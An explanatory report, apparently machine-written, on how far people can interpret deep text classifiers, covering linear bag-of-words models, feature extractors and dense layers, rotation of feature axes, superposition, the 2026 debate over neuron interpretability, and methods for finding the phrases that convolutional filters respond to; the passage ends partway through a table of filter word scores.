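# Transparent and opaque deep text classifiers: how far people can understand hidden features

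## What makes a text classifier transparent or opaque?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. Most classifiers learn from examples labelled by people. The simplest ones learn a number for each word, so anyone can look up the number for *awful* and see which class that word makes more likely. Deep text classifiers, which pass the text through several layers of a neural network, also consist of numbers, but normally nobody can say what those numbers stand for. Researchers call a model transparent if a person can follow how it works, and opaque, or a black box, if they cannot.

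People use opaque classifiers for many everyday tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) puts neural encoders with an added classification layer first among the model families for fast decisions, such as whether to flag an email as spam or whether a chatbot's answer is safe to display. Specialised models can make such a decision in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large language model typically needs half a second to five seconds.

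### A classifier that a reader can check

The standard transparent example is the bag-of-words linear classifier. It discards word order and keeps only how often each word of its vocabulary occurs in the text. Training gives every word one weight, positive if the word is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against, and adds one constant, the bias. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, write the score as

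z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

For a bag of words, xᵢ is the count of word i, wᵢ is its weight and b is the bias. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the score z into a probability.

The example below uses the review "Great cast, great music, awful plot" and made-up weights for a classifier trained on film reviews.

| Word | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 2 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
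| awful | 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| music | 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| cast | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| plot | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| bias | | | +0.1 |
| **Score** | | | **+1.3** |

A score of 1.3 gives a probability of 0.79, so the model classifies the review as positive. The reader can check every line and work out what would have changed the result. With one fewer *great*, the score drops to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so the classification becomes negative. Someone who thinks that mentioning the plot should not count against a film can set that weight to zero and predict the effect. Each review's score rises by 0.2 for every time it contains *plot*, and all other scores stay the same. The reader can also see the model's limitations. For example, "not great" adds the full 1.5 for *great*, plus whatever weight *not* has, because the counts do not record word order.

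With more than two classes, each word needs one weight per class. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with positive, negative and neutral reviews, in which an exclamation mark has the weights 3.5, 3.1 and −5.3. The exclamation mark suggests strong feeling of either kind, so it counts against the neutral class. The weights form a matrix W with one row per class, and the model computes one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier is softmax(Wx + b).

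In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) in effect tested how far a word's weight follows from its meaning. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, to write all 8,012 weights of a bag-of-words classifier for AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics. Claude saw the topic names and a list of 2,000 frequent words, but no articles. Its classifier was right on 84.5% of the test articles, compared with 86.6% for ordinary training on 10,000 labelled articles. So most of what training would have put into the weights was already available to anyone who knew what the words meant.

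People give up transparent models mainly for accuracy, and the gain is often modest. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a safety filter for Polish text, reports validation scores of 0.868 for a linear classifier and 0.911 for a fine-tuned neural network. On text from a different source, the scores fell to 0.462 and 0.496. The linear model also used word pairs and fragments of three to five characters, which are harder to read than words. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) compared models that sort documents by how sensitive their contents are. The best neural network had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 89.3%, and the best classical model had 86.95%. One of the neural networks, RoBERTa, did slightly worse than that classical model. Even so, a few points can matter a great deal for a filter that handles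 millions of messages.

### The extractor and the dense layer

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, a paper about how people might debug deep text classifiers, divide such a model into two parts. The extractor, which they write M_f, turns a text x into a list of d numbers, the feature vector f = [f₁, f₂, …, f_d]. Each number in the list is a feature. The dense layer, M_c, turns the feature vector into class probabilities:

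M_f(x) = f

M_c(f) = softmax(Wf + b) = p

Here W has one row for each class and one column for each feature, b holds one bias per class, and p is the list of probabilities. The dense layer uses the same formula as the bag-of-words classifier, with f in place of x. But x₃ might be the count of the word *great*, while f₃ is the output of whatever computation the network learned in training.

Extractors usually begin with an embedding, a table that maps each word to a vector of, say, 300 numbers. Training on large amounts of text places words with similar uses near one another, but this arrangement does not always suit the task. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, found that the nearest neighbour of *bad* was *good* in a popular set of ready-made vectors, but *terrible* after further training on film reviews.

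Kim's network is the model for the convolutional extractor. It uses filters, each of which is a set of weights that slides along the text and covers h neighbouring words at a time. At position i the filter multiplies the word vectors in its window by its weights, adds a bias and applies a simple non-linear function g:

cᵢ = g(w · x_{i:i+h−1} + b)

For each filter, the extractor keeps only the largest cᵢ in the text as a feature. A text of any length therefore yields one feature per filter, and each feature depends on the single phrase that best matched its filter.

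A recurrent extractor processes text word by word, updating a vector called its hidden state at each step. The usual variant, the LSTM, uses learned gates to control how much of the old state is kept at each update. A bidirectional LSTM processes the text once forwards and once backwards. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tried a version with 15 hidden units in each direction and took each unit's largest value over the text as a feature, giving 30 features in total.

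*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, which processes all positions together. Each layer has a self-attention step, which recomputes the vector at every position as a weighted mixture of information from the other positions, and a feed-forward block, which then transforms each position separately. Several attention "heads" work in parallel in each layer, and each computes its own key, query and value vectors, which determine what it mixes (*A Primer in BERTology*, 2020). *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) puts a special marker in front of every text and uses the final vector at the marker's position for classification. In the smaller version of the model, that vector has 768 features. Fitting the model to a two-class task adds only 1,536 weights in the dense layer, but it also adjusts all 110 million parameters underneath.

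The network that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used in their main experiments is far smaller, and its parameters can be counted by hand. It has word vectors of 300 numbers and ten filters for each of the widths 2, 3 and 4, so d = 30. A filter of width 2 has 2 × 300 weights and a bias.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filters of width 2 | 10 × (2 × 300 + 1) | 6,010 |
| Filters of width 3 | 10 × (3 × 300 + 1) | 9,010 |
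| Filters of width 4 | 10 × (4 × 300 + 1) | 12,010 |
| Extractor, without embedding | | 27,030 |
| Dense layer, two classes | 2 × 30 + 2 | 62 |

The embedding adds another 120,000,600 numbers, which the researchers took ready-made and did not train. The dense layer has only 62 numbers, so a person with a calculator could run it in a few minutes. That person would still not know why the classifier labeled the text positive, because a term like "0.137 times feature 12" doesn't show what feature 12 represents.

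Depth only partly explains why a classifier is opaque. Ok and Lee also had Claude write the weights of a small convolutional network and a small transformer for AG News, again without any articles, and these reached 83.9% and 83.7%. An author who can assign a purpose to each weight can apparently write a deep network too. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error, without assigning a purpose to any of them. Still, the architecture does seem to add to the opacity. Changing one written line reliably left unrelated answers unchanged when Claude wrote facts for answering science questions into a sparse table, but not when it wrote them into a transformer.

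### Senses of transparency

This report has so far used "transparent" in several senses. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes them, and recent work such as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the same terms.

Simulatability means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Later studies with human subjects often measure it by asking people to predict a model's output. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency means that we understand what the learning procedure will arrive at.

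A linear bag-of-words classifier with a vocabulary of 50,000 words is decomposable, because each weight corresponds to one word. It is not simulatable, because nobody can hold 50,000 weights in mind or see at a glance how the model will treat texts in general. Lipton concluded that a large enough linear model could be less transparent than a compact neural network. In discussing decision trees, he also distinguished the size of a model from the work needed for a single prediction. By that second measure, the linear classifier is easy to follow, because a six-word review involves at most six of its weights.

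The small dense layer, by contrast, is easy to simulate, with only 62 parameters, but it isn't decomposable. Lipton requires inputs to be understandable and explicitly rules out anonymous ones, which this layer has. As for training, Jurafsky and Martin point out that the error of logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear classifier, is convex. It has no local minima other than the global one, so gradient descent can find the minimum from any starting point. Training a multi-layer network has no such guarantee, even if people later understand its features.

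Decomposability has a limit even for word weights, because each weight describes what a word contributes alongside all the other entries in that particular model. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk can switch from negative to positive depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. Similarly, if the vocabulary gains the phrase *not great* as a separate entry, the weight of *great* will probably change, even though the word's meaning stays the same.

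### The claim of 2020

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues accept that people cannot interpret either the feature vector or the parameters that produce it. But they argue that if we understood which patterns in the input each feature captures, "we can comprehend the overall reasoning mechanism of the model", since the dense layer "then becomes interpretable". Once each feature is labelled with the patterns it responds to, this last layer can be read much like the bag-of-words table. Instead of "*great*, +1.5", an entry might be "phrases that praise the food, +1.5". A reader could then see whether the model relies on sensible evidence and whether each piece of evidence counts towards the right class. They could also switch off features that do not belong, and the researchers went on to let people do this.

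If people can label the hidden features, they can understand the dense layer, because it differs from an ordinary linear classifier only in having unlabeled inputs. Whether they can label the features is less certain. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues explicitly assume that each feature captures some pattern or quality of the input that is useful for the task, but a feature that responded to unrelated phrases would be hard to label.

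"Overall reasoning mechanism" is also too broad a term for a readable last layer. In their two-class network, that layer has 62 of the 27,092 trained parameters. If a feature reacts to "not good" and "not worth it", the label "negated praise" makes its weight readable, but it does not explain how the filter recognised those phrases or whether "hardly good" would activate it.

An experiment on pictures separates these two parts of the claim. Ok and Lee asked Claude to write classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When Claude worked from raw pixels, which have no names, its classifiers reached 21 to 28% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. Then a pretrained image network converted each patch of a picture into one of 256 codes. For each code, Claude looked at five pictures containing it, named the objects in them, and wrote a table scoring the code for each class.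 The table reached 96.1%, compared with 98.0% for gradient descent with 45,000 labelled pictures. Once the inputs to the last layer had names, the last layer was easy to write by hand. The codes were a favourable case, because each patch gets exactly one code, while a text gives every feature some value. The image network, which Ok and Lee credit for the accuracy, was no easier to understand than before.

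## Why are the hidden vectors and weights hard to read?

The numbers inside a deep text classifier come without pictures or names, unlike the image codes that Claude scored, which were named from their pictures. Missing names are the easiest obstacle to get around. Layers also combine their inputs in ways that no single weight describes, the axes of a feature vector can be arbitrary, and one unit may respond to several unrelated things. In 2026, researchers began to openly dispute how common that last problem is.

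### Weights on inputs without names

In a bag-of-words classifier, each weight applies to a specific word. In the small convolutional network of Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, a filter of width 2 has 600 weights, and each multiplies one coordinate of a word vector. The vectors come from GloVe, a public collection. Coordinate 17 of a GloVe vector has one value for *awful* and another for *Tuesday*, but it has no name, so a reader learns nothing from knowing that the filter's weight for it is −0.31.

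In this network, simple arithmetic can convert a filter's weights into scores for individual words, because the embedding is a finite table of about 400,000 words and the filter adds up its products before it does anything else. Multiplying the first 300 weights by a word's vector and adding the products gives that word's score when it comes first in the pair. The other 300 weights give a second list of scores, for words in second place. Together the lists have about 800,000 entries, but each entry is labeled with a word. The filter's value at any point in the text is the first word's score plus the second word's score plus the bias.

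The method stops working when there is a second layer, because the inputs to that layer are units of the first layer instead of words. It would still work if layers only multiplied and added, because then W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x, and the product of the two matrices would again hold one weight per input. Networks apply a non-linear function between layers, which prevents the matrices from being combined this way. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

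A made-up network with two words is enough to see the effect. Let *good* and *not* each count as 1 if the text contains them and 0 otherwise, and let

h = ReLU(good + not − 1)

f = good − 2h

| Words in the text | h | f |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| *good* | 0 | 1 |
| *not* | 0 | 0 |
| *not* and *good* | 1 | −1 |

Adding *good* to an empty text raises f by 1, but adding it to a text that already contains *not* lowers f by 1. This is useful behaviour that the bag-of-words model couldn't produce with single words, but it means that no single weight in the network gives the effect of *good* on f. In this case a reader can still work out the effect from the four weights and the bias. With k ReLU units, however, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off units, each with its own effective word weights. For 30 units, the limit is about a billion combinations.

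Max-pooling, which keeps only a filter's largest value, also makes features depend on context. The phrase "good food" may set a feature's value in one review but have no effect in another, where "superb food" produces a higher value. In a transformer, self-attention brings in context at every layer. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the ideal as reading a network like a computer program, with one description that holds in every context. They name context-dependent units as one obstacle to this.

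### Rotating the axes

Even if someone has the patience for all this, feature 1 may not stand for anything in particular.

A feature vector f = (3, 1) and a class with weights w = (2, −1) give a score of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes the feature vector to (1.41, 2.83) and the weights to (2.12, 0.71).

| | Feature vector | Weights | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
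| Before the turn | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | 6 and −1 | 5 |
| After the turn | (1.41, 2.83) | (2.12, 0.71) | 3 and 2 | 5 |

The score has to stay the same, because it depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. If R is the matrix that performs the rotation, then RᵀR is the identity matrix, and

(Rw) · (Rf) = wᵀRᵀRf = w · f

For a whole dense layer, replacing f with Rf and W with WRᵀ leaves every text's probabilities exactly the same but changes the explanation. In the first row, the second feature counts against the class, while in the second row both features count in favour of it. Nobody can tell from the classifier's outputs which version is right, and a vector of 768 features has infinitely many such versions.

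This argument applies only if the extractor could just as well have produced the rotated vector. An extractor whose last step is multiplication by a matrix M could have, because training might instead have arrived at RM, a matrix of the same size, where R is the rotation matrix. Averaging the vectors over all positions in a text doesn't change this, because the average of the rotated vectors is the rotated average.

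A ReLU removes the freedom to rotate the hidden vector, because it acts on each coordinate separately. It turns the vector (3, −1) into (3, 0). Rotating (3, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (2.83, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither number is negative. Rotating back then gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0), so the rotated network computes something different. Rotation also changes the result of max-pooling. If two phrases give a pair of filters the values (3, 0) and (0, 3), the largest value for each filter is 3, so the features are (3, 3). After the same rotation, the phrases have the values (2.12, 2.12) and (−2.12, 2.12), and the largest values are (2.12, 2.12). Rotating these back gives (3, 0), which loses the second phrase's value of 3. The function tanh, which squeezes every coordinate into the range from −1 to 1, also depends on the choice of axes.

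The rotation argument therefore does not apply to the convolutional classifier, which uses ReLU and max-pooling, or to an LSTM, which applies tanh and gates to each coordinate. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite earlier work on an LSTM that processed text letter by letter. One of its units tracked the length of the line, and others tracked whether the current letter was inside quotation marks or brackets. It would be odd for single axes to match these features if the axes were arbitrary.

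The order of the hidden features is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one training run doesn't correspond to feature 12 in the next. With ReLU and max-pooling, their scale is arbitrary too. Multiplying a feature by 10 and dividing the weights applied to it by 10 leaves the output unchanged, so a large weight isn't necessarily an important one.

BERT is a less clear case. Standard implementations pass the marker's final vector through another layer with tanh before the dense layer, which makes the axes somewhat different from other directions. But tanh barely changes small numbers (tanh 0.1 is 0.0997), so this effect is weak when the values are near zero. Without that layer, the last step is a normalisation that treats nearly all directions alike, apart from a scaling factor for each coordinate that the dense layer could absorb. Common training methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for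 each weight separately, may still favour some axes over others.

Researchers call the axes that a model's architecture singles out a privileged basis. An experiment in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) shows how much these axes can matter. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, the beginnings of sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with *like* and not *likes*. They ranked the model's internal units by estimated influence on this choice, kept the most influential ones, fixed all others at their average values and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb survived. To preserve this preference, they needed about a hundredth as many units when they used the activations directly after the non-linear function in each feed-forward block as when they used the block's output,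 which comes one matrix multiplication later. They suspect that the privileged basis explains the difference.

### Several concepts in one unit

A privileged axis makes training more likely to line concepts up with axes, but it doesn't guarantee exactly one concept per axis. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated input patterns. In a text classifier, for example, one feature might be high for both "melted cheese" and "asked for a refund". The dense layer has only one weight per class for that feature, so the feature affects a class's score in the same way whether the text praises the cheese or mentions the refund.

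*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation of polysemantic neurons to a 2016 paper, which described neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon in the brain "mixed selectivity". In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) cite theoretical work from as early as 1981 that gave reasons to doubt that representations correspond to single units. They add that transformer attention heads are also polysemantic, so moving from units to larger components doesn't solve the problem.

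The best-known explanation is superposition. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions. A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to each other, so some must overlap if there are more than d concepts. (The superposition literature calls these concepts "features", but a feature of a text classifier is one coordinate of its feature vector.)

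Suppose an extractor for restaurant reviews has two features but represents three concepts, placed 120 degrees apart around a circle.

| Concept | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the food | 1 | 0 |
| Complaint about the price | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Mention of delivery | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Feature 1 goes up with praise for the food and down with comments about price or delivery. Feature 2 separates price from delivery and does not change with food. Neither feature stands for a single concept, although the extractor distinguishes all three.

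To read a concept back, one multiplies each entry of the stored vector by the matching entry of that concept's direction and adds up the products. The same calculation on any two of these directions gives −0.5, so each readout is the concept's own strength minus half the combined strength of the other two. The unwanted contribution from the other two is called interference.

| Text contains | Stored vector | Readout for food, price, delivery | After ReLU |
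|---|---|---|---|
| Food | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Food and price | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Food, and a faint complaint about price (0.4) | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If the text contains one concept, ReLU removes the interference. With two concepts at full strength, the readouts identify the right concepts but at half their true strength. If the second concept is faint, its readout drops to zero, and if three concepts are equally strong, they cancel out and every readout is zero.

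The arrangement is useful only if concepts rarely occur together. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of reviews, then 99% of the reviews that contain any of them contain just one. If each appears in half of all reviews, that figure is 43%. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports the corresponding result for small trained networks, which represented five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions and reconstructed them through a ReLU. When the concepts occurred often, the trained networks represented only the two most important ones, each on its own axis. When the concepts were rare, the networks represented additional ones in the same two dimensions, with some interference between them.

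A dense layer has no ReLU between the feature vector and its weighted sum, so it passes the interference on. In the example, the three directions add up to zero, so the effective weights of the three concepts must too. If a class has weights of +2 for praise for the food and −1 for complaints about the price, its weight for mentions of delivery must be −1, whether or not delivery has anything to do with the class. The bias cannot change this, because it is the same for every text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes a related limit for two overlapping concepts. As they become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost completely, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained. More dimensions make the overlaps smaller, but the effective weights cannot all be independent when there are more concepts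 than features.

Superposition also makes weights deeper in the network hard to read. Turner and colleagues argue that this would be true even if researchers had a perfect list of a transformer's concepts. Layers would still communicate through the residual stream, the running sum of vectors to which every layer adds its output, and this stream has far fewer dimensions than there are concepts. As a result, the calculated connection between two concepts through the stream can have a large weight even if they never occur together in real text. Turner and colleagues call such a weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections that went unused over millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The −1 for delivery is a small example of the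 same problem, and someone who saw it might invent a reason why delivery counts against the class.

None of this proves that polysemantic units in trained networks come from superposition. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) also reports the view that they arise by accident, through regularisation and noise during training. The toy models assume that each concept corresponds to one direction, an assumption that *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* questions.

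### The argument over neurons in 2026

Most of the recent evidence on mixed units comes from the neurons of large language models, which are the hidden units inside the feed-forward blocks. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. In the small model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That same year, OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations in a much longer list of units.

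In January 2026, Arora and colleagues revisited the question by comparing neurons with the units of sparse autoencoders on the verb task. Once they had switched to a better method for estimating influence, the neurons did as well as the autoencoder units. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and fixing them at their average values removed nearly all of that preference. A second task required getting from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. The researchers found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step and could change the answer by changing them. The sentences in the verb task follow four simple templates, so the figure of 200 applies to a very narrow decision. Finding that few neurons matter also doesn't show that people can understand them.

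Cammarata made that second claim in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped write some of the papers that made polysemantic neurons famous. In current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata treats each sign as a separate pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

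These percentages depend on judgement, as Cammarata says. Anyone making the estimate has to decide how weak an activation can be and still count, and what "one thing" is. For example, the neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Using only strong activations in small samples, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

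The standard example of a polysemantic neuron, from the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the same network, a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, which researchers took as an example of superposition. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later part of the network recovers the supposedly hidden car feature. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in versions with an improved architecture and the same size and training data. Versions with less capacity had neurons for coarser concepts, such as cars in general, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated ones.

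Cammarata explains most of the remaining oddities by what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, one neuron responded first to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history shows how one pattern led to the next, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic. Knowing the history may not make the neuron much easier to describe, since the description still has to cover both patterns.

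*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, followed in November with measurements on a larger Qwen model. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents describe each neuron they studied, then gave the description to another model. With it, that model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

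Random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, hardly any random passage will come close to triggering it, so even a rough description will do well. Separating Colorado from Utah would better test whether the description is exact. The 73% is better evidence, since reaching it requires predicting roughly how strongly the neuron activates on each token. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's strong activations usually serve only a few purposes, which a short description can cover.

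In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds *John*. The two triggers look unrelated without the shared name, which an automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

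That result is compatible with a lot of polysemanticity in the older sense, because the *John* neuron responds to two unrelated subjects. It suggests that people who describe a unit only by its inputs can miss its function. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons are related to the fact.

The objections came within weeks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models instead of one, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The other families of "dense" models, which have no separate experts,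 showed the same trend.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The study also qualifies the figure of 92.2%. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that is active for every token. Counting its neurons, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that share to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective partly because the router had sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. inneratom-ai had not yet repeated that check on the model Tigges and colleagues used. The result may not carry over, because the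 choice of expert in that model depends much less on what the token is.

These numbers are compatible with Cammarata's 90%, which is about how many functions a neuron has. inneratom-ai had only announced a study to test that. If both findings are right, each neuron has a sensible description, but nobody could read the 286,000 descriptions behind one token. For a classifier, the count of 200 from the verb task is perhaps the closer comparison, because it concerns a single decision between two options, whereas the loss covers everything a language model might output next.

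In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raised another objection, asking which documents lay behind the Goodfire results and whether those results would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks, or patterns that the model has to pick up from the prompt itself. This matters for a spam filter because spammers deliberately write messages unlike those in its training data. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, found that neither neurons nor learned dictionary units fully succeed at both explaining the model's activity accurately and staying clear when the text changes.

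The 2023 view that neurons are hopeless to interpret looks wrong for current language models. The case for superposition as the general cause of polysemantic neurons has also weakened. The number of neurons with a single function is less certain, because the best-known estimate comes from preliminary audits with a flexible threshold.

### From neurons to the features of a classifier

A feature vector differs from a layer of such neurons, most of all in transformers. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. That vector is generally nonzero in every coordinate. The smaller BERT model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so 36,864 neurons add to the same 768 coordinates at the marker's position, with some rescaling along the way. The attention heads add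 to them too. Even if every neuron had a single clear function, each coordinate would still mix the contributions of many neurons.

Evidence from language models suggests the same. Arora and colleagues got their compact results from activations inside the feed-forward blocks, and needed about 100 times as many units one matrix multiplication later. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, partly because interference everywhere would cause too much noise. If that is right, a classifier that takes its features from the residual stream takes them from where concepts overlap, and evidence that neurons are readable would do little to help people read its feature vector.

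The number of concepts that must share the vector probably depends on how the extractor was trained. With two classes, softmax uses only the difference between the two scores, so the dense layer effectively reduces the vector to one number. An extractor trained only to make this decision has little need to represent hundreds of concepts separately. BERT, by contrast, learned its vectors by predicting missing words in large amounts of text, and fine-tuning starts with all the information those vectors contain.

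The features of the convolutional classifier are much closer to neurons. Each is the output of one filter after a ReLU, so its axis is not arbitrary, and it is never negative, so only its high values need describing. But the neuron studies used language models with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, while this extractor has 30 filters. Cammarata's image networks had coarser neurons when they had less capacity, which would suggest that these filters respond to something broad, like praise in general. However, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite work on convolutional text classifiers in which one filter could respond to more than one pattern of words, so a reader has to check what each filter responds to.

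## How can one find the input patterns that a feature captures?

In a convolutional classifier, each feature is the value of one filter at one place in the text, so the phrase that produced it is easy to find. Researchers run the network, note where the filter reached its largest value, and read the words there. Repeating this over a training set gives a list of phrases for every feature. Features in recurrent and transformer classifiers depend on the whole text, so researchers have to estimate how much each word contributed.

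### Phrases that matter and phrases that don't

Even the simple lookup needs care, because max-pooling returns a phrase for every filter and every text, even when no phrase in the text activates the filter strongly. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) examined networks that classified reviews of films, electronic products and local businesses as positive or negative. One favourable review called a product "nice looking" and said it "offers good protection". In that review, a filter that counted towards the negative class had its largest value at "looking and offers". Jacovi and colleagues call such n-grams (runs of n neighbouring words) accidental, and they call an n-gram deliberate if the filter gave it a high value.

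To separate the two, they look for a threshold for each filter. They assign the filter to the class for which the dense layer gives it the largest weight. Then they run the network on many texts and record the feature's value and whether the network chose the filter's class. The purity of a threshold t is

purity(t) = (texts with f ≥ t that went to the filter's class) / (all texts with f ≥ t)

They use the lowest threshold with a purity of at least 0.75. Suppose five texts have the values 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.1, and only the last two went to the filter's class. A threshold of 2.0 has a purity of 2/3, which is too low, and 2.6 has a purity of 1, so they use 2.6.

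As a check, the researchers set all values below the thresholds to zero. On the film reviews, this removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its values, so a reader who studied its phrases would have learned almost nothing about how the network classifies text.

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020) object in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* that accidental n-grams still influence the output, and that the method works only if a single dense layer follows the pooling. The first objection is fair for individual texts, because each low value still enters the weighted sum, and average accuracy can stay the same when texts switch class in both directions. The threshold also depends on the rest of the network. Jacovi and colleagues point out that each filter agrees less often with the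 final decision when there are more filters, so requiring the same purity excludes more phrases.

*Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) questions whether large values matter more. Replacing each filter's largest value with its second-largest, third-largest and so on made performance go up and down without a pattern. But a network that keeps the second-largest value is a different classifier, so this is weak evidence about which values matter in a network that keeps the largest.

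### Several families in one filter

Jacovi and colleagues split a filter's value into the word scores described in the previous section. They call each position in the filter's window a slot. The scores below come from a filter of width 3 in their network for product reviews.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best phrase in real reviews | *still* 1.58 | *working* 1.22 | *perfect* 3.62 | 6.42 |
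| Best word for each slot | *saves* 2.52 | *delight* 2.29 | *invaluable* 4.19 | 9.00 |

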